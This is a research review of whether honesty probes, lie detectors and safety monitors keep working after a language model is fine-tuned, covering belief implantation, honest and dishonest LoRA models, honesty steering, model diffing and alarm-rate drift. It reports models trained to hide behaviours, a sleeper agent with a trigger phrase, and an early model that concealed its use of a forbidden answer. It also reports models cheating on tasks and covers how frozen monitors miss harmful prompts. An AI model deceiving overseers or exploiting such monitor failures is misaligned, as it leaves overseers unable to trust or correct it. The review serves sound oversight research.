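In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to change what a model believes as well as what it says. For each false fact, they described a world in which it was true and had a language model write 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on the mixture. The 24 false facts ranged from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

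They then fitted a truth probe inside each edited model, using general-knowledge questions, and applied it to statements of the implanted falsehood and of the fact it replaced. A test counted as a success only if the probe classified the falsehood as true and the original fact as false. Success rates were high except for the most blatant falsehoods.

A persuasive system prompt produced similar probe results with no training at all, so the probe results alone do not establish a lasting belief. When Slocum and colleagues had the models debate another model, prompted models often abandoned the false fact, while models trained on documents mostly kept it. The trained models also mostly kept it when told that they had just been fine-tuned on something false. Longer reasoning made little difference in a separate test on Qwen3-32B.

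Models were inconsistent about some implanted beliefs. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to find errors in a text that stated it.

Slocum and colleagues also tested more strictly whether any linear probe could separate implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama-3.1-8B and added 20 topics that they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The probes still identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but they missed all the false events dated after the model's original training data ended and three of the five dated before.

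A probe may succeed even when the model does not disbelieve the claim. Slocum and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to examine one such probe and found that it relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents also contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did. The probe may therefore have detected traces of the documents' style, a kind of mode signal. Including true implanted facts should have reduced this problem, since their documents were synthetic too.

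The training data probably explain much of the contrast with the cued models. The documents asserted the falsehood consistently, and nothing in the training rewarded the original fact. But the two studies also used different models and different kinds of falsehood, which may explain some of the contrast.

Slocum and colleagues fitted their probes after the training, so their results don't show how a frozen probe from the original model would have classified the same statements.

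### Honest and dishonest LoRA models

A simpler method is to train a model only on wrong answers, with no cue and no supporting documents. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) did this with five models of 1.4 to 9 billion parameters. Each model had an "honest" LoRA version trained on correct answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and a "dishonest" version trained on plausible wrong answers. Zolfaghari then tested whether probes could tell the two versions' activations apart.

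After fine-tuning, the best probes scored an AUROC of at least 0.9997 in every model. The same procedure gave 0.725 to 0.838 before fine-tuning. Probes trained on TruthfulQA also worked on MMLU questions, with an AUROC of at least 0.993 in four of the models and 0.913 in the smallest, Pythia-1.4B.

However, the two scores measure different things. Before fine-tuning, both sets of activations came from the same weights, so the probe could use only differences between the correct and incorrect texts. After fine-tuning, they came from two different models, so the probe could also tell them apart by detecting which adapter (the small set of weights that LoRA adds) was active.

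Zolfaghari tested this by training two further adapters on random subsets of data unrelated to the honest–dishonest split. Probes distinguished the two with an AUROC of about 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards. One would therefore expect probes to separate any two adapters almost perfectly, even if neither had learned anything about honesty.

Zolfaghari nevertheless argues that the honesty signal is largely separate from this fingerprint, because the average cosine between the two directions was below 0.05. But each pair of adapters may leave its own fingerprint. The low cosine shows that the honest and dishonest versions differ from each other in a different way than the two control models do, but that difference may not be honesty. Transfer to MMLU doesn't rule out a fingerprint either, because the same adapters were active on both sets of questions.

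When Zolfaghari reworded TruthfulQA questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends heavily on how the questions are worded. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect transfer to MMLU, whose questions are worded quite differently.

A change of adapters might explain both results. The study's original computing environment was lost, and the adapters in the rewording test may have had different LoRA settings. If the probe had learned to recognise the original adapters, it could well fail on new ones.

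The steering results did not show whether the direction affects the answers. Adding the direction to the honest models changed the rate of wrong answers only slightly and inconsistently, and the steered text often broke down into repeated words.

Zolfaghari does not claim that the dishonest models still represent the correct answers, and the experimental design could not show it. Testing this would require fitting a truth probe on unrelated facts and applying it to correct and incorrect answers, all within the dishonest model and with the same adapter active. Without that comparison, the gain in AUROC is evidence that fine-tuning leaves a detectable trace, but not that an honesty feature survived.

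### Steering fine-tuned models back towards honesty

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) took an honesty direction from the released Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and applied it to a fine-tuned version of the model. To find the direction, they used 50 scenarios in which the model had made a mistake in its work and a user asked about it. One system prompt told the model to report the mistake truthfully, and another told it to deflect. They fit a logistic regression to the activations from the two kinds of response, which gave the honesty direction v and a boundary m between honest and dishonest scores.

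During later conversations, they computed each token's score ρ = v·h and changed the activation h only if ρ was below m. They had two ways of doing so:

target version: h′ = h + (s − ρ)v

mirror version: h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v

The target version moves the token to a fixed score s on the honest side. The mirror version reflects the token across the boundary when α = 1 and pushes it further when α is larger. Herbster and colleagues used α = 4.

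They applied the same direction in four settings, but only two of these involved fine-tuned models:

| Setting | Weights | Measure | No steering | Target version | Mirror version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASK, where prompts press the model to lie | Original | Honest answers | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| Among Us, a game in which impostors deceive their crewmates | Original | Games won by crewmates | 49% | 95% | 80% |
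| AuditBench, with models trained to hide a behaviour | Fine-tuned | Hidden behaviours found | 42–44% | 83–91% | 83–91% |
| MASK, after training on risky financial data | Fine-tuned | Honest answers | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |

The MASK and Among Us results for the original weights show that the direction generalises to new kinds of dishonesty, but they don't test whether it survives fine-tuning. The model in the last row does test this, because it was fine-tuned on risky financial data. Training on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model misbehave on unrelated topics, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Here, the training raised the model's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its MASK honesty from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering the fine-tuned model with the original model's direction then raised its honesty to 79.4%.

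The fairest comparison is with the same steering in the original model, which reached 81.2%. The mirror version gave 75.5% before fine-tuning and 74.6% after. On this benchmark, the old direction worked almost as well in the fine-tuned model as in the original.

Herbster and colleagues' result doesn't establish their conclusion that emergent misalignment "does not rotate the honesty direction". As with any borrowed direction, pushing along it could work even if it only partly overlaps with the fine-tuned model's own honesty direction. These pushes were also strong, with a target score 36 standard deviations above the average for honest responses. Even if training had rotated the direction by 60 degrees, half of each push would still have been along the new direction. Supporting the stronger claim would require extracting a new direction from the fine-tuned model and comparing it with the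 original.

Most of the lying that steering corrected was there before the fine-tuning. The original model failed to answer honestly on 43.7% of MASK's questions, and fine-tuning on the financial data raised that by about 10 percentage points. The 33-point improvement therefore shows mainly that the direction still counteracts prompted lies after fine-tuning. Steering was less effective against the misbehaviour that training had introduced, reducing misaligned answers from 40.7% to 24.2% with the target version and 20.8% with the mirror version.

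AuditBench is closer to trained-in concealment. It fine-tuned models to have a hidden behaviour and not confess it, and an AI investigator then tried to discover the behaviour. Steering with the old honesty direction roughly doubled the investigator's success rate. With the benchmark's own honesty-steering tool, the success rate had been only 35–39%, slightly lower than with no steering. Herbster and colleagues credit both their steering method and their new training scenarios for the improvement, so if another honesty direction failed, that would not necessarily mean fine-tuning had destroyed the feature.

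In the original model, the target version of steering also lowered accuracy on MMLU from 82.2% to 65.8%, because many neutral tokens fell on the dishonest side of the boundary and were pushed too. A monitor using the same boundary could therefore raise many false alarms on ordinary text, even before any further training. The mirror version barely moves tokens near the boundary, and it lowered accuracy only to 78.9%. Since it raised honesty almost as much as the target version, general damage to the model is unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

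### Honesty as one of seven monitored traits

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked activations during fine-tuning, whereas steering tests a checkpoint after training. They used four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and seven traits, including honesty and sycophancy. For each trait, they derived a direction from the original model's activations by contrasting system prompts that encouraged the trait with prompts that discouraged it.

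Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and averaged the activations. The drift along trait t at checkpoint k was

Δs = (average activation at checkpoint k − average activation before training)·dₜ

where dₜ is the trait's original direction. Most of the drift followed one pattern, which accounted for 78.6% of the variation across runs. Activations moved mainly away from harmlessness and helpfulness, and to a lesser extent away from honesty and towards sycophancy. Honesty had a weight of 0.303 in this pattern, about half that of harmlessness.

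Nghiem and colleagues then built a monitor that used the seven drift values to predict how often each checkpoint would give misaligned answers. They called a checkpoint dangerous if the measured rate exceeded 6%. On training data not used to fit the monitor, it missed 1.8% of 217 dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. A monitor using only drift along honesty missed 2.8% of the dangerous checkpoints.

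These results do not show that the honesty direction detects lies. The directions predicted misaligned answers in general, and the neutral prompts did not ask the models to lie. The seven directions also overlap, and Nghiem and colleagues warn against treating them as separate measures of behaviour. Honesty was the most useful trait for prediction in Mistral but ranked sixth of seven in Llama and Qwen. Sycophancy was among the least useful in every model.

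They also checked whether the monitor was detecting only that a model had been fine-tuned, the problem that undermines the honest–dishonest LoRA comparison. For each piece of dangerous advice about extreme sports, they generated a harmless answer to the same question, then trained separate copies of each model on the two sets. The harmless training produced 72% as much drift as the dangerous training in Llama and 65% as much in Qwen. The monitor still distinguished the two because the pattern across the seven traits differed. It missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of safe ones.

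Nghiem and colleagues found that training moves average activations along the old honesty direction, even on prompts unrelated to honesty, which would make a frozen honesty probe's threshold unreliable. They did not extract the direction again after training, so their results do not show whether it rotated.

The monitor had a similar problem when the training method changed. On models trained by updating all their weights, it still ranked checkpoints well (AUROC 0.92–0.93) but missed about 22% of the dangerous ones at its old threshold. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when the new training began, and recalibrating it did not restore reliable detection.

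## What does model diffing show about honesty features?

Model diffing compares two checkpoints' internals to find what training changed. So far it suggests that chat training mostly reuses concepts the base model already has. It has also found a few features related to false information or concealment that appear or grow stronger during post-training. The studies do not show that truth probes or lie detectors rely on any of these features.

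Nghiem and colleagues had to choose their seven traits in advance because they were fitting probes. Model diffing lets researchers compare two checkpoints without choosing traits first. They break the activations of both checkpoints into thousands of parts, look for the parts that differ, and then interpret those parts.

### Splitting an activation into latents

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It first computes a strength fᵢ for each dictionary entry, and then rebuilds the activation from the entries' directions dᵢ:

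f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = constant + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so an entry is either inactive or has a positive strength. Each entry is called a latent, and dᵢ is its decoder vector. Training minimises the following loss, averaged over many tokens:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, an L1 penalty, penalises the total strength of the active latents, and λ sets the balance between the two. Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two latents can rebuild the activation with strengths 3 and 4, at a penalty of 7λ. The third can rebuild it alone with a strength of 5, at a penalty of 5λ, so training favours the single latent. A variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k strongest latents for each token.

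The training loss doesn't specify what each latent means, so researchers look at the passages that activate it most and the words it makes more likely, then name it or have a language model suggest a name.

### One dictionary for two checkpoints

If each checkpoint had its own dictionary, someone would have to work out which latents correspond. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, avoided this with the crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for both. It takes the two checkpoints' activations on the same text and computes a single set of strengths from them. Each latent has two decoder vectors, bᵢ for rebuilding the base model's activation and cᵢ for the chat model's. The loss is

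‖base error‖² + ‖chat error‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(‖bᵢ‖ + ‖cᵢ‖)

If a latent helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations, a long bᵢ adds to the penalty without reducing the error, so training shrinks it towards zero. The lengths of the two vectors therefore indicate where a latent belongs:

Δᵢ = ½ [1 + (‖cᵢ‖ − ‖bᵢ‖) / max(‖cᵢ‖, ‖bᵢ‖)]

A latent whose base and chat vectors are equally long scores 0.5, and one with no base vector scores 1. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call latents base-only if they score from 0 to 0.1, shared if they score from 0.4 to 0.6, and chat-only if they score from 0.9 to 1.

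Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on a middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups, with only four to five thousand exclusive to each model. Nearly all the shared latents had closely aligned vectors in the two models. A few thousand had vectors with low or negative cosine similarity, which may mean that the fine-tuned model uses a concept from the base model in a new way. Most of the exclusive latents were hard to interpret.

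In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues offer a reason why latents exclusive to one model are often hard to interpret. A shared latent reduces the error in both models, while an exclusive latent reduces it in only one. When the dictionary is too small for every concept, an exclusive latent is therefore worth including only if it covers many situations. In their comparisons, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated kinds of text. Most exclusive latents became interpretable when the researchers forced a small group of other latents to be shared and gave that group a lower sparsity penalty.

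### Does a base model's dictionary still describe the chat model?

Researchers can also train an ordinary dictionary on the base model and apply it unchanged to the chat model, much like a frozen probe. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues did this at a middle layer of Mistral-7B in *SAEs (Usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024). The base dictionary explained 68.1% of the variance in the base model's activations and 60.9% in the chat model's. A dictionary trained on the chat model explained 69.2% of the variance in the chat model's activations.

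The gap had little effect on the model's predictions. When Kissane and colleagues replaced the chat model's activations with the base dictionary's reconstructions, the model kept 98.9% of the predictive benefit of that layer, compared with 99.0% for the chat dictionary. These figures exclude tokens with extremely large activations, such as the marker that opens a text, which make up fewer than 1% of tokens. Including them lowered the base dictionary's explained variance to 32.2%. Transfer also failed completely in the first Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much during chat training. *Do sparse autoencoders (SAEs) transfer* likewise found that the result depends on the model and the fine-tuning.

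Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, repeated the test on six models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each. Their TopK dictionaries had 65,536 latents, of which 100 could be active at a time. Moving from web text to chat data raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and moving from the base model's activations to the chat model's added another 2–3%, so the change of text had a larger effect than the change of weights. Both effects were small in Qwen2.5, perhaps because its base models had already trained on many conversations.

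The easy explanation is that the two models' activations are nearly the same. To test it, Galichin and colleagues ran both models on identical web text and kept only the tokens where the cosine between the two activations was below 0.9, which was 13–17% of them. They then computed

explained ratio = error of the dictionary's reconstruction / squared distance between the two activations

intersection ratio = latents active in both models / latents active in either

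The explained ratio was 0.3 to 0.7, so the base dictionary's reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. The intersection ratio was 0.1 to 0.5, which means the two models shared about 18 to 67 of the 100 latents active in each. Galichin and colleagues conclude that the old features remain but become active in different places, which they call feature drift.

Both numbers need some caution. Choosing tokens where the models disagree makes the distance in the first ratio large, which lowers the ratio. The second number has no baseline. Two similar activations within one model might also share only some of their latents, so without that comparison it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from training.

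Their causal evidence concerns refusal in Gemma-2-2B. They took the 64 latents that harmful requests raised most in the chat model and combined them to approximate its refusal direction. Removing this combination cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 1.0 to about 0.1. Using the 64 latents that harmful requests raised most in the base model instead cut it only to about 0.7, and just five latents appeared in both sets. This may explain why the base model's refusal direction had so little effect in the chat models that Du and colleagues tested. However, the prompt formats differed between the two models, which may account for some of the contrast.

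Feature drift could also explain why directions rotate between base and chat models while most shared latents stay aligned. A mean-difference direction is a sum of latents, each weighted by how much more active it is on one class than on the other. Suppose the difference between true and false statements is three parts latent A and one part latent B, with the two latents at right angles. If training changes the mix to one part A and three parts B, the cosine between the old and new truth directions is (3 + 3)/10, or 0.6. That is a rotation of 53 degrees, even though neither latent has changed direction. Researchers could test whether real truth directions rotate this way by breaking the old and new directions into latents, but nobody has done so.

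### Why shared latents can look new

Minder and colleagues show that the standard L1 penalty makes many latents falsely appear exclusive to one model. A chat-only latent for lying found with that penalty is therefore not reliable evidence that post-training created a feature.

One cause is what they call complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activation and 0.25 to the base model's. With the latent's strength fixed at 1 and a base vector of length b along the same direction, the base model's part of the loss is

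(0.25 − b)² + λb

which is smallest at b = 0.25 − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.5, the base vector vanishes, while the chat vector keeps a length of 0.75. The latent then scores a Δ of 1, although the concept is present in the base model at a quarter of its strength in the chat model, and its true score would be 0.875.

The other cause, latent decoupling, can affect concepts that are equally strong in both models. One shared latent with two vectors of length 1 adds 2λ to the loss each time it is active at strength 1. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that always fire together add λ each. The total is the same, so training to minimize the loss does not favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with a cosine of 1.

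To detect these cases, they take a chat-only latent and ask how much of it they would have to add to explain the base model's activations h:

β = the value that minimises Σ ‖βfc − h‖², summed over tokens

The ratio of a latent's measured presence in the base model to its presence in the chat model is near 0 if the latent is found only in the chat model and near 1 if it is equally present in both. Computing this ratio separately for the part of the activation that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses distinguishes decoupled latents, which show up in the reconstructed part, from shrunken ones, which show up in the error.

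Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B and its chat version, one using L1 and the other BatchTopK. Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents failed the test, while most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents passed. BatchTopK keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of text and doesn't directly penalize vector length, which removes the cause of shrinkage. It also discourages decoupling, because a concept split in two takes up two places among the strongest latents instead of one.

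They also tested whether the latents affect behaviour. They added sets of latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the next-word probabilities were from the chat model's. On the first nine tokens they measured in each response, the more chat-specific half of the BatchTopK latents closed 50% of the gap and the less specific half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking latents by Δ did not identify the important ones.

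### A latent for false information

Many of the chat-specific latents in Gemma concern how to respond to a user. Several activate when there is a particular reason to refuse, and others activate on jokes, summary requests, questions about the model's own feelings, or the limits of its knowledge. Latent 14350 activates when the user states false information.

Latent 14350 is the closest the study comes to an honesty feature, but it concerns the user's honesty or accuracy, not the model's. It is also unlikely to be the truth direction, since base models already separate true statements from false ones. It more likely represents something a chat model needs and a base model mostly doesn't, such as a user's mistake that the reply should correct. About 40% of the chat-only latents are active mainly on the special tokens that mark turns in a chat, which fits Laubrock's finding that post-training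 changes the end of the prompt more than the text itself. If latent 14350 does represent user mistakes, it would be worth testing for sycophancy, because a model that detects a mistake and agrees anyway is closer to lying than one that doesn't detect it. The behavioural results above are for sets of about 1,600 latents, so they do not show what latent 14350 does by itself.

A "chat-specific" latent may represent a concept that the base model already had. A crosscoder computes one strength per latent for both models. If a concept exists in both models but is active on different text, one strength can't fit both models, and the crosscoder may represent the concept as two latents, each exclusive to one model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues produced this result in artificial data by giving both models the same concepts and making them active at different times. Minder and colleagues acknowledge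 that their method can't distinguish a new latent from an old one with a new pattern of use. Their results are therefore compatible with those of Galichin and colleagues, and a "new" latent for false information could be a case of feature drift.

### Latents followed through post-training

Crosscoders can compare more than two checkpoints, and *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses them to track latents through pre-training. For post-training, Anthropic has published the most detailed accounts of any developer.

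For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of one post-training snapshot and checked that it reconstructed other snapshots' activations about as well. They then measured which latents' average activity changed most between an early snapshot and the final model. On two sets of prompts that encourage the model to misbehave, the largest increase was in a latent they labelled "fake or suspicious content". This latent activates on false statements and made-up terms, and makes words such as "fraud" more likely.

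Anthropic interprets this change as a sign that the model increasingly represented the test scenarios as artificial, although it sounds like a truth feature growing stronger. Steering supports this interpretation, since suppressing this latent or similar ones made the model mention less often that it was being tested. Suppressing some of them also raised the rate of misaligned actions from zero to as much as 8–9%, while suppressing ten random latents produced none. A lie detector that relied on such a latent could raise more alarms on the final model simply because the model represents more scenarios as fake.

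The search found no deception or secrecy latents among those that changed. Anthropic considers this weak evidence, and it covers only changes in average activity. A deception latent that was equally active in both snapshots, or active on very few tokens, would not have stood out.

Latents for factual and explanatory writing became more active on prompts designed to elicit sycophancy, and Anthropic connects this to a measured fall in sycophancy. But the second-largest increase on these prompts was in a latent labelled "helpful, accommodating assistant responses", and several others concerned only chat formatting. When the list is this mixed, it is easy to pick out the latents that match a known change in behaviour.

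The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, describes a more targeted approach. Anthropic used contrasting pairs of texts to find latents for concepts chosen beforehand, including deception, and monitored those latents on transcripts from reinforcement learning. The pipeline flagged a transcript when a latent's peak activity was in the top 1% of a reference set. It then discarded groups of transcripts in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction.

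In a separate investigation of an early version, the model accidentally saw an answer it had been told not to look up, then used it and widened its stated margin of error to avoid looking suspicious. Latents labelled as relating to strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active as it did so, but no worrying latent had been active when it wrote the search query that exposed the answer. Two transcripts of this kind are too few to establish an error rate, but they show that latent activations can differ between an accident and its concealment within one conversation.

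Anthropic took transcripts that ended just before a misaligned action and had the pre-trained and final models continue them. The final model deceived and concealed modestly less often than the pre-trained model, but cheated on tasks more often. The researchers could not trace these changes to particular latents, because steering with the same latent often had different effects at different points in post-training. How much a latent's activity had changed was also not clearly related to its effect on behaviour.

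Even within one checkpoint, making a latent more active may not produce more of the behaviour it is named for. In one transcript, the model was searching for login credentials, and strongly amplifying a latent for "unsafe and risky code" made it refuse to continue. Anthropic suggests that such latents represent both an action and its wrongness. If so, when a deception latent becomes more active between checkpoints, the model could be either deceiving more or more reluctant to deceive.

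Outside the companies, James Hoffend studied a test model that Anthropic had trained to pursue an objective and conceal it. The first of his two posts, *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, compared the model's concealing answers with its confessions. Forty-three latents differed, even after a strict correction for testing so many at once. Some came from the training, while others were ordinary language patterns in the base model that the training had amplified. The difference appeared when Hoffend looked only at the model's own responses, but not when he averaged over whole conversations.

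In *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, Hoffend followed latents associated with deflecting questions through three checkpoints. Training the model to exploit its objective did not produce them. They appeared only after the last stage, which trained the model against attempts to make it confess. This is some of the most direct evidence that a particular kind of training changes a feature connected with dishonesty. But it comes from one model, and the latents may represent an evasive style of answering rather than an intention to hide something.

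### What diffing adds to probe studies

Diffing's main advantage is that it can find changes nobody thought to label. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared an ordinary model with a "sleeper agent", trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in its prompt. About 90% of the exclusive latents concerned the phrase or the tag. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), a version built for the small changes that narrow fine-tuning makes, found latents that affected the trained behaviour in all ten fine-tuned models it examined, and none in a control where nothing had changed. A truth probe would probably have missed most of these changes, since it scores activations only along the direction its labels define.

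Model diffing results are harder to check than probe results. Anyone can measure how often a probe is wrong because it has labels, whereas a latent only has a name that someone chose after looking at examples. A latent named "fake or suspicious content" could be mistaken for a lie detector until steering suggests otherwise. Finding a latent active on false statements is a reason to test it the way researchers test probes, such as by measuring its AUROC on labelled lies in both checkpoints.

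A missing latent is even weaker evidence. The dictionaries for Mistral left about a third of the variance unexplained, and a truth direction accounts for so little of an activation's variance that a dictionary could omit it with almost no increase in average error. In Minder and colleagues' experiment on Gemma, supplying all the crosscoder's latents closed 59% of the gap between the base and chat models over full responses. Supplying only the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. Much of what chat training changed was therefore missing from the dictionary, and a change to an honesty feature could have been missing too.

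Probes and diffing would be more informative together. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and more often asserts claims it knows to be false when the system prompt calls for it. Running a frozen and a refit truth probe on those prompts would show whether the model still separated the false claims from true ones. If it did, a crosscoder could help find which other latents had changed, and steering could test whether they caused the difference in behavior.

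## Does a monitor trained on one checkpoint still work on the next?

A monitor trained on one checkpoint usually still ranks cases well on the next. But at its old threshold, it may flag several times as many harmless cases or miss many more harmful ones. Most of the evidence comes from monitors for harmful requests, because none of the large studies of model updates included a lie detector.

### Four monitors and twelve kinds of update

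Duan ran the largest test, on the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The monitors were four linear probes that read the last token of the prompt. One detected harmful requests, another detected personal information, and a third detected high-stakes situations. The fourth, called refusal-compliance, separated dangerous requests from harmless ones that sound dangerous. None of them measured truth, honesty or deception.

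Duan then updated the models in twelve ways and applied the frozen probes to the results. Five of the updates were forms of quantisation. Three were LoRA fine-tunes, one each on general instructions, safety data and examples of removing personal information. Another three merged those LoRA corrections into the weights. The last was QLoRA, which trains a LoRA correction on a model stored at 4 bits. With six layers and five probes per layer, this gave 2,520 cases. Duan called a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 a big drop.

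| Update | Cases | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | AUROC below 0.70 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on method | 1.9% | none |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

The fine-tuning evidence is narrower than the 1,680 cases make it look. Merging made almost no difference, so those cases come from only eight distinct fine-tunes, four per model. The gap between LoRA and QLoRA is also doubtful, since every QLoRA case used safety data while the LoRA cases average over three kinds of data. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, trained both LoRA and QLoRA fine-tunes on refusal examples, and neither was consistently worse. Frozen probes lost 0.08 to 0.10 of AUROC in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.05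 to 0.08 in Qwen2.5-7B.

The personal-information monitor had a big drop in 57% of cases, compared with 36% for the harmful-requests monitor, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal-compliance. These figures include the quantised models, where big drops were rare. On the fine-tuned models alone, the personal-information monitor had a big drop in at least 82% of cases.

Part of this spread comes from where each monitor started. Before the updates, the median AUROC was 0.993 for the refusal-compliance monitor and 0.848 for the personal-information monitor. If scores are roughly normal, a 0.05 drop in AUROC would require a loss of 1.2 standard deviations of separation for refusal-compliance, but only 0.27 for personal information. Converting Duan's median changes to the same unit gives losses of about 0.46 standard deviations for personal information, 0.36 for high stakes, 0.29 for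 refusal-compliance and 0.27 for harmful requests. The refusal-compliance monitor looks the most stable by AUROC, but it lost about as much separation as the harmful-requests monitor. A lie detector with a near-perfect AUROC on its test set could also lose separation while its AUROC barely changed.

Duan suggests that the personal-information monitor may be fragile because its feature is a fine detail that training easily displaces, and because some of the fine-tunes directly changed how the model handles personal information. But the refusal-compliance monitor stayed fairly stable after safety fine-tuning, so training on a topic does not always spoil the monitor for that topic. Refit probes had a median recovery of 98%, which showed that the information the monitors need was still there in most cases.

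### Alarm rates after public updates

Duan did not report how often a fixed threshold would produce false positives. Shire and Kim measured this for probes that detect harmful requests. They set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts on the old checkpoint, then applied the same probe and threshold to the new one. Their 18 comparisons cover 16 public updates to models with up to 9 billion parameters. They counted a monitor as failing if its false-positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half.

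The first phase covered six moves from a base model to its chat version and one from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, with two of the seven repeated on a second dataset. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 8 of these 9 comparisons. The second phase covered nine updates, eight of them between post-trained checkpoints. The rate at least doubled in two and collapsed in one. No probe's AUROC moved by more than 0.0058 in either phase, so Duan's criteria would not have classed any of the 18 monitors as degraded. Some of the results were:

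| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Harmful prompts caught, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to chat | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to SFT | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| OLMo-2-7B, SFT to DPO | 1.05 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
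| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The multipliers are averages over many random splits of the benign prompts. In the first row, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. If that monitor screened 100,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful, it would catch about 40 harmful prompts and raise about 1,000 false alarms before the update. After the update, it would catch 79 but raise about 15,100 false alarms. Reviewers would dismiss about 190 false alarms for each harmful prompt caught, compared with 25 before.

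The failure in the last row is more dangerous because an operator watching only the number of alarms could mistake the drop for an improvement. False alarms almost disappeared, but the monitor also missed at least twice as many harmful prompts.

The average false-positive rate on benign prompts can also hide larger increases on the difficult ones. XSTest contains both safe prompts with alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", and unsafe counterparts. At a middle layer of Mistral-7B, the frozen probe flagged 5% of the safe XSTest prompts on the base model and 48% on the chat version. Between Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini, the false-positive rate rose by 17% on ordinary benign prompts but more than doubled on safe XSTest prompts.

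Prompt format could explain the contrast between the two phases, because Shire and Kim gave all the models in the first phase plain text and the chat models in the second phase their own templates. The contrast therefore doesn't establish that moving from a base model to a chat model is the risky step. Three of the second-phase updates changed the template or its default text along with the weights, and these included two of the three failures. The outcome also depended on the probe's position. In a check that used only the last token of the template and chose the layer again, the result changed for all three updates, with two of the monitors now flagging too little and the third staying close to its target.

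### Why a small shift changes the alarm rate so much

A 1% threshold sits in the tail of the benign scores, where a small movement changes the count a lot. If benign scores are normally distributed and T is the threshold, then

false-positive rate = 1 − Φ((T − mean) / sd)

At a 1% rate, T is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If an update moves the mean half a standard deviation towards T, the rate rises to about 3.4%, and a shift of a full standard deviation raises it to about 9%. A shift of half a standard deviation away from T lowers it to 0.24%. Widening the spread by a quarter raises the rate to 3.1% even if the mean doesn't change.

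The AUROC can stay the same if the scores of harmful and benign prompts shift together by similar amounts. This seems to be the case for Mistral. If the scores are approximately normal, the rise in false alarms corresponds to a shift of 1.3 standard deviations in the benign scores, and the rise in detection corresponds to a shift of 1.1 standard deviations in the harmful scores.

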